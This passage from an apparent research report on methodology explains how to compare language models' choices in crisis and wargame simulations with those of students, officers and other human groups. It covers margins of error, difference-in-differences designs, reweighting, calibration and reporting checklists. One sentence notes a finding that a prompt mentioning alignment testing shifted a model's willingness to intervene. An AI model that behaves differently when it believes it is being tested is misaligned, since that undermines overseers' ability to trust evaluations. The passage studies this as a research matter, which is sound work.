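In the counterterrorism experiment by Mintz and colleagues, 65% of the students and 92% of the officers recommended doing something. Suppose a model recommends doing something in 80% of 1,000 runs. That is 15 percentage points above the students and 12 below the officers. With 46 students and 50 officers, the margins of error are about 14 and 8 points, so both differences are statistically significant. Without making a mistake in the analysis, a researcher who compared the model with the students could report that it is too eager to act, and one who compared it with the officers could report that it is too passive.

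The two results are connected by an identity:

model − experts = (model − students) + (students − experts)

In this example, the identity is −12 = 15 + (−27). A researcher who has tested only students knows the first term, 15, but has to get the second, −27, from another source. Leaving out the second term means assuming it is zero. The identity also holds when each group's level is replaced with its treatment effect.

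The identity shows when a comparison with students is enough to support a claim about experts. A model that acted in 40% of runs would be 25 points less active than the students and 52 points less active than the officers. The student comparison would understate the gap with officers but get its direction right, provided officers really are more active than students. The student data and the estimated gap between students and officers could not show that a model is more active than officers, even if the model acted in every run. Such a model would exceed the students' 65% by 35 points, but the officers' lead over the students could be anywhere from 11 to 42 points, given its margin of error.

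The choice of model can also reverse the verdict. In the earlier study by Chupilkin, average willingness to intervene, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A human group that averaged 20 would have been far more willing to intervene than GPT-4o and far less willing than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The wording of the prompt could have the same effect, given his later finding about a sentence that mentions alignment testing. A claim that compares "language models" with "humans" is therefore incomplete unless it names the models, reports the instructions they received and describes the people.

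### How many experts are enough

For a yes-or-no choice, the 95% margin of error on a group's level is roughly

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the share who choose the action and n is the number of independent decisions. For an action that half of Lamparth and colleagues' 48 expert teams chose, the margin is about 14 points. Counting each of the 214 players as a separate decision would cut it to 7 points and make the result look twice as precise as it is.

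Estimating a treatment effect takes more data because the researcher has to split the teams between conditions. A difference-in-differences between experts and students has four cells. With 24 teams in each cell and opinion evenly divided, each cell's average has a variance of 0.25/24. The four variances add up to 0.042, so the standard error is 0.204 and the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 40 percentage points.

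The table compares this with simpler estimates. The third row assumes 80 games for the model, as in *Human vs. Machine*, with half in each condition.

| Estimate | Human teams | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' level | 48 | ± 14 points |
| Experts' treatment effect | 48 | ± 28 points |
| Model's treatment effect minus experts' | 48 | ± 36 points |
| Students' treatment effect minus experts' | 96 | ± 40 points |

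Running the model thousands of times would reduce the third margin from 36 points towards 28, but not below it, because the experts' own treatment effect would still be uncertain. Researchers would need 384 expert teams to reduce that uncertainty to 10 points, or about 1,700 people at the team size in *Human vs. Machine*. Friedman recruited even more officials, but for a short task rather than a wargame.

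Rare actions are also hard to compare when the expert sample is small. If none of 48 expert teams launches a nuclear weapon, the true rate among such teams could still be as high as about 6%. A model that launched in 4% of runs would therefore not have been shown to be more likely to launch than the experts.

More runs also can't make up for having few scenarios. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses, but many came from the same scenario and tended to be similar. They therefore calculated each model's rates within each scenario, then averaged them across scenarios so that every scenario had equal weight. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled scenarios rather than individual responses. A study with a single crisis can't estimate uncertainty this way, however many times it runs the model.

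Whether a model is more or less warlike than a comparison group can depend on the scenario. In *The Prompt War*, GPT-4o mini's average score was 30 when a country was considering an invasion of a separatist island and 43 when it was considering whether to defend a partner. If a group of people averaged 37 in both scenarios, the model would be less warlike than the group in the first and more warlike in the second.

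### When professionals are scarce

Researchers who can't recruit enough professionals can reweight a public sample to match the elites' mix of age, sex and education. Kertzer applied this adjustment to survey answers, and here it is used to predict what elites would choose. It assumes that a fifty-year-old man with a master's degree from the public sample would make the same choice as an official with those traits. Reweighting can remove differences between the two groups that come from measured traits, but it fails wherever training or experience in office affects the choice.

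Reweighting also reduces precision. Suppose 80% of elites are men over 45 with postgraduate degrees, but only 50 people in a public sample of 1,000 fit that description. Reweighting gives those 50 people 80% of the weight. The sample is then only as precise as an ordinary sample of 78, and its margin of error rises from 3 percentage points to 11. Researchers could avoid most of this loss by recruiting more such people from the start, which should still be easier than recruiting officials.

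A second approach uses a small expert sample to calibrate a large student one. All 48 expert teams could play the untreated version of a game, while 400 student teams split evenly between the untreated and treated versions. The researchers would then estimate the untreated level from the experts and the treatment effect from the students. The students' effect would have a margin of error of 10 points, compared with 28 for an effect estimated by dividing the expert teams between the two versions. Adding the students' effect to the experts' untreated level would estimate how experts would behave under the treatment, with a margin of 17 points.

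Those margins are correct only if experts and students respond equally to the treatment. The design can't test this assumption because no expert sees the treated version, so it is best kept for treatments that any player can understand.

Researchers might also use the gap between two groups on some questions to estimate the gap on another. If officers and students have both answered a set of questions, a line fitted to the two groups' averages can predict the officers' average answer to a new question that only students have answered. These predictions could be imprecise even with a correlation as high as the 0.87 that Guntermann and Lenz found between elites' and non-elites' answers. If elites' support varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical prediction error would be about 10 points, and a 95% range for the elites' answer to a new question would extend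 about 19 points either way.

This kind of calibration assumes that the gap follows the same pattern on the new question as on the old ones. In the experiment by Mintz and colleagues, officers and students chose two of the options at almost the same rates, but differed by 27 points in how often they chose to do nothing. A researcher who had calibrated on those two options would have missed that difference.

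The simplest alternative is to report several groups side by side, such as students, a public sample and however many professionals agree to take part. This needs no assumption about how the groups are related, as long as each conclusion is limited to the group that supports it. Readers can then see whether a model falls between the groups or escalates more than all of them, in which case the verdict doesn't depend on which group they prefer.

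A group missing from a study may not fall between the groups that were tested. In the study by LeVeck and colleagues, elites fell outside the range between students and online workers on patience, demands and offers.

Reporting groups side by side is usually the best of these designs, even if the expert sample is small. Readers can see from a wide margin of error how little the researchers know about professionals. Reweighting and calibration can produce narrower margins, but those margins don't account for the chance that the underlying assumption is false.

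### What to report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers who use a human comparison group to report its size, qualifications, recruitment, results and testing conditions. They must also report any important differences between the human and AI tests. Developers who have no human group must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. Jensen and colleagues give such an explanation for their benchmark.

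Crisis studies need a few additions, because they have no correct answers and their results may depend on who took part. A study that compares a model with people should report:

- the claim that the comparison supports, and the population that the claim is about;
- the number of people and of independent decisions, with teams counted as teams;
- the participants' professions, ranks, years of experience, countries, ages, sexes and education, with results by profession where privacy allows;
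- how and when the researchers recruited and paid them, and how many people declined;
- any difference between what the people and the model read, how long they had, whether they could discuss the problem, and what they knew about the purpose of the test;
- each group's levels and treatment effects, with margins of error;
- if the participants come from a different population than the claim does, the assumption that connects the two and any evidence for it.
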